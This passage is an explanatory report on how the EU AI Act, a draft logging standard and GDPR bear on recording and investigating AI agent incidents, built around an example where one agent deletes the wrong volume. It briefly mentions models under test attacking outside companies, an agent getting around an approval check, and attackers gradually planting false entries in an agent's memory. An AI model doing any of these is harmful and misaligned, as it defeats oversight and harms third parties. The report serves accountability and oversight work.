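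The reporting duty is in a different chapter and took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Read literally, the amended Act may give this duty little or no effect before December 2027, because the amendments also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They exempt systems already on the market before the new dates, unless the design later changes significantly.

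The exemption could matter a lot for agents, because companies often replace an agent's model while keeping the rest of the system. The amendments don't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system broadly enough to include agents, but a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The logging duty would normally apply to an agent that ranks job applicants. It probably would not apply to Dana's agents, although they could delete production data. The amended Act does not count systems used solely for purposes such as service efficiency, automation or convenience as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The logging duty probably would not apply to an ordinary coding agent either, such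 as the one in the PocketOS case.

The term "Agentic AI" appears in the amendments only in a list of technology codes. Organisations that certify high-risk systems use these codes to describe their expertise, so the mention creates no logging duty.

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty. Article 55 seems a more likely basis than Article 73 for reporting incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where models under test attacked outside companies. As Pustozerova and colleagues note, the code of practice for these providers acknowledges that a company cannot rely on reconstructing an incident afterwards.

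### The standard on AI system logging

A technical standard could settle some of what Article 12 leaves open. The main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Its public summary describes common capabilities, requirements and a "supporting information model" for logging events, which defines the kinds of information in a log and how they relate. Neither the summary nor Article 12 names PROV, OpenTelemetry or any other existing data model.

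Voting on an earlier draft of the standard closed in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached its final-draft stage by June. A European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was also still a draft and had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it.

CEN/CENELEC's entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European version of the international standard, gives a planned publication date of 14 June 2027. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to adopt the standard before the first logging duties begin. A company that follows a harmonised European standard can be presumed to comply with the law, but only after the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

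### A proposal to report the whole trajectory

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova and colleagues propose describing an agent incident as a trajectory, the sequence of steps that led to it. Harm from an agent can depend on a file it read or a memory it wrote much earlier, while an ordinary AI system may cause harm through a single output. They propose that companies collect the context, the reasoning text, the runtime trace (messages, connected systems and execution logs) and the agent's degree of autonomy.

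Their proposed fields ask for far more detail than the law:

| Proposed field | Example from Dana's run | Named in Article 12? |
|---|---|---|
| All messages between user and agent | Dana's request | No |
| All reasoning text | What A wrote about vol-7 before giving the order | No |
| Data read and written, with versions or full copies | The text of notes.md | Only for biometric identification: matched input and reference database |
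| Tools available and used, with arguments and responses | B's deletion of vol-7 | No |
| Delegation chain, identities and access tokens | The chain from Dana to A to B | Only for biometric identification: people who verified the result |
| Messages between agents | A's order to B | No |
| Autonomy by design and in practice | Whether B could delete without approval, and whether it did | No |

The proposal calls for both the design and what happened in the run for autonomy, tools and the arrangement of agents. This would help an investigator decide whether the design was at fault. If the harness always let B delete volumes without approval, the fault was there before Dana's run began. If the design required approval and B deleted vol-7 without it, the investigator would look for how B got around the check.

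The proposal's table of fields surprisingly omits timestamps and context. Pustozerova and colleagues call the context even more relevant than the runtime trace and want companies to store all of it in a tamper-proof format. The table does include access tokens, which would be dangerous to store in full because anyone who read the log might be able to use them. An identifier for each token would usually be enough to trace its use.

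The proposal is a synthesis of expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested it on real incidents. It concentrates on attacks, though its description of the agent could also be used for accidents like Dana's. Six months may be too short a retention period for attacks, because an attacker can plant false entries in an agent's memory gradually, and the logs of the first entries may be gone before anyone recognises the attack.

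Article 73 would not require reporting a planted memory that had not yet caused harm. Pustozerova and colleagues want reporting schemes to cover the fields they identify, but they leave open which should be mandatory.

### Whether a lawful log could omit the stale line

Suppose that A and B worked inside a high-risk recruitment system and vol-7 held applicants' files. After December 2027, the company's log of the run might contain only these entries:

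- 10:02, A read notes.md.
- 10:03, A started B.
- 10:04, B deleted vol-7, success.

This log would probably meet a narrow reading of Article 12. It records the event that created the risk, and the company could use it to monitor what its agents do. The article explicitly requires companies to log input data only for biometric identification, so a company could argue that other systems have no such requirement.

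aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, interprets the first purpose in Article 12 more broadly, as identifying the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. On that reading, the three entries would not be enough, because an investigator could not learn from them that the notes listed vol-7 under staging. Article 12 also requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a regulator could reasonably expect more traceability from a system that can destroy applicants' files.

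As worded, Article 12 requires a system to be technically able to record events, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs it generates. A company could install tracing software that can store message content but leave that option off, as it is by default in OpenTelemetry. It could then keep every log the system produced, and none would contain the stale line. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying Article 12, which could rule this out.

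The Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. This covers part of one of the three categories of evidence that Ezell and colleagues list. The documentation would describe how the company designed the harness, but not what A read on the day.

### The conflict between keeping and deleting

A log that included the stale line would probably include much else from the run's full context, which can contain customers' emails, employees' names, passwords and trade secrets. Under the amended AI Act, the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, still applies to personal data in these logs. It requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can often demand earlier erasure, but exceptions include data a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim.

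datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That baseline is firmer for the events that Article 12 clearly requires than for the full text of every context. A company that keeps the text as well may have to justify it separately, for example by its need to investigate incidents. The vagueness of Article 12 could therefore discourage cautious companies from keeping the text that an investigator most needs.

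Pustozerova and colleagues warn that incident reports create another disclosure risk, because someone could attack a company just to force it to reveal confidential information in the report. Like Ezell and colleagues, they would have a company keep more than it discloses, and they suggest that standardised reports use broad categories instead of narrative. This protects privacy, but a category such as "wrong resource deleted" would do little to help another company prevent the same mistake. Investigators would still need access to the detailed log.

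Some customers go further and require the model provider by contract to store nothing. This limits what a breach at the provider could expose, but it also leaves the provider with no copy of the context or the full reasoning text to hand over after an incident. The deployer still has a duty to keep the logs of its own harness. If the harness received the reasoning in encrypted form, the deployer can store that too, but can read it later only if the provider still has the key and agrees to use it. If Dana's company had such a contract and had also left content capture off, there might be no copy of what A read.

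### Separate storage, deletable keys and redaction

A company can reduce the conflict by storing the text separately from the event log, as OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive data, and deleting the text sooner. It might keep the log, with a hash of each text, for five years and the text for six months. In the seventh month, an investigator could still tell that A read notes.md before it started B, but would need another copy of the file to find the stale line.

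Hashes of short texts give less privacy than they seem to. If a company has 500 volumes, anyone who knows their names can hash all 500 in a moment and see which one matches a given hash. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but an investigator then needs the key to check a document.

Encryption lets a company erase text without breaking a tamper-evident log. The harness encrypts each text with a separate key, stores the keys elsewhere and computes the hash chain over the encrypted entries. To erase a text, the company destroys its key. Nobody can then read the text, but the encrypted entry stays in the log and the chain still verifies. If the chain were computed over the unencrypted text, an auditor could no longer check it after the erasure.

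The number of keys determines how much evidence an erasure destroys. With one key per run, one customer's request could make the whole run unreadable, including A's instructions and the notes. With one key per message, the company can limit the erasure to what concerns that customer, but it has to find every copy. If a customer's email enters the context after the tenth of 100 model calls and stays there, the next 90 contexts contain it. A harness that stores each text once and refers to it from each context has only one copy to erase, apart from anything the model quoted or paraphrased in its own messages.

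Someone could also destroy a key to get rid of evidence. The log should therefore record who deleted each key, when and why, and someone outside the team that ran the agent should control the keys. The company would also need to destroy any backups of the key, and its data-protection authority would have to accept destroying the key as erasure even though the encrypted text still exists.

Redaction removes sensitive details before the harness stores the text. It works well for passwords, since an investigator rarely needs the password itself. But a filter that replaced every volume name with "[removed]" would hide the link between the notes and the deletion. Replacing vol-7 with the same invented name throughout would preserve the link, though the investigator would need a protected list of the real names to match the log with the hosting service's records.

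Even careful redaction makes forks less reliable, because the model would receive different text from what A read. It can also remove the evidence completely, as it did in Zhu and Pu's test on real failures. Encryption keeps the original available until the company destroys the key, so it is better for text that might explain an action.

All these methods follow a schedule set before the incident, so a company also needs a way to suspend deletion for a particular run as soon as anyone suspects harm. The suspension has to cover the keys and the separately stored text as well as the log.
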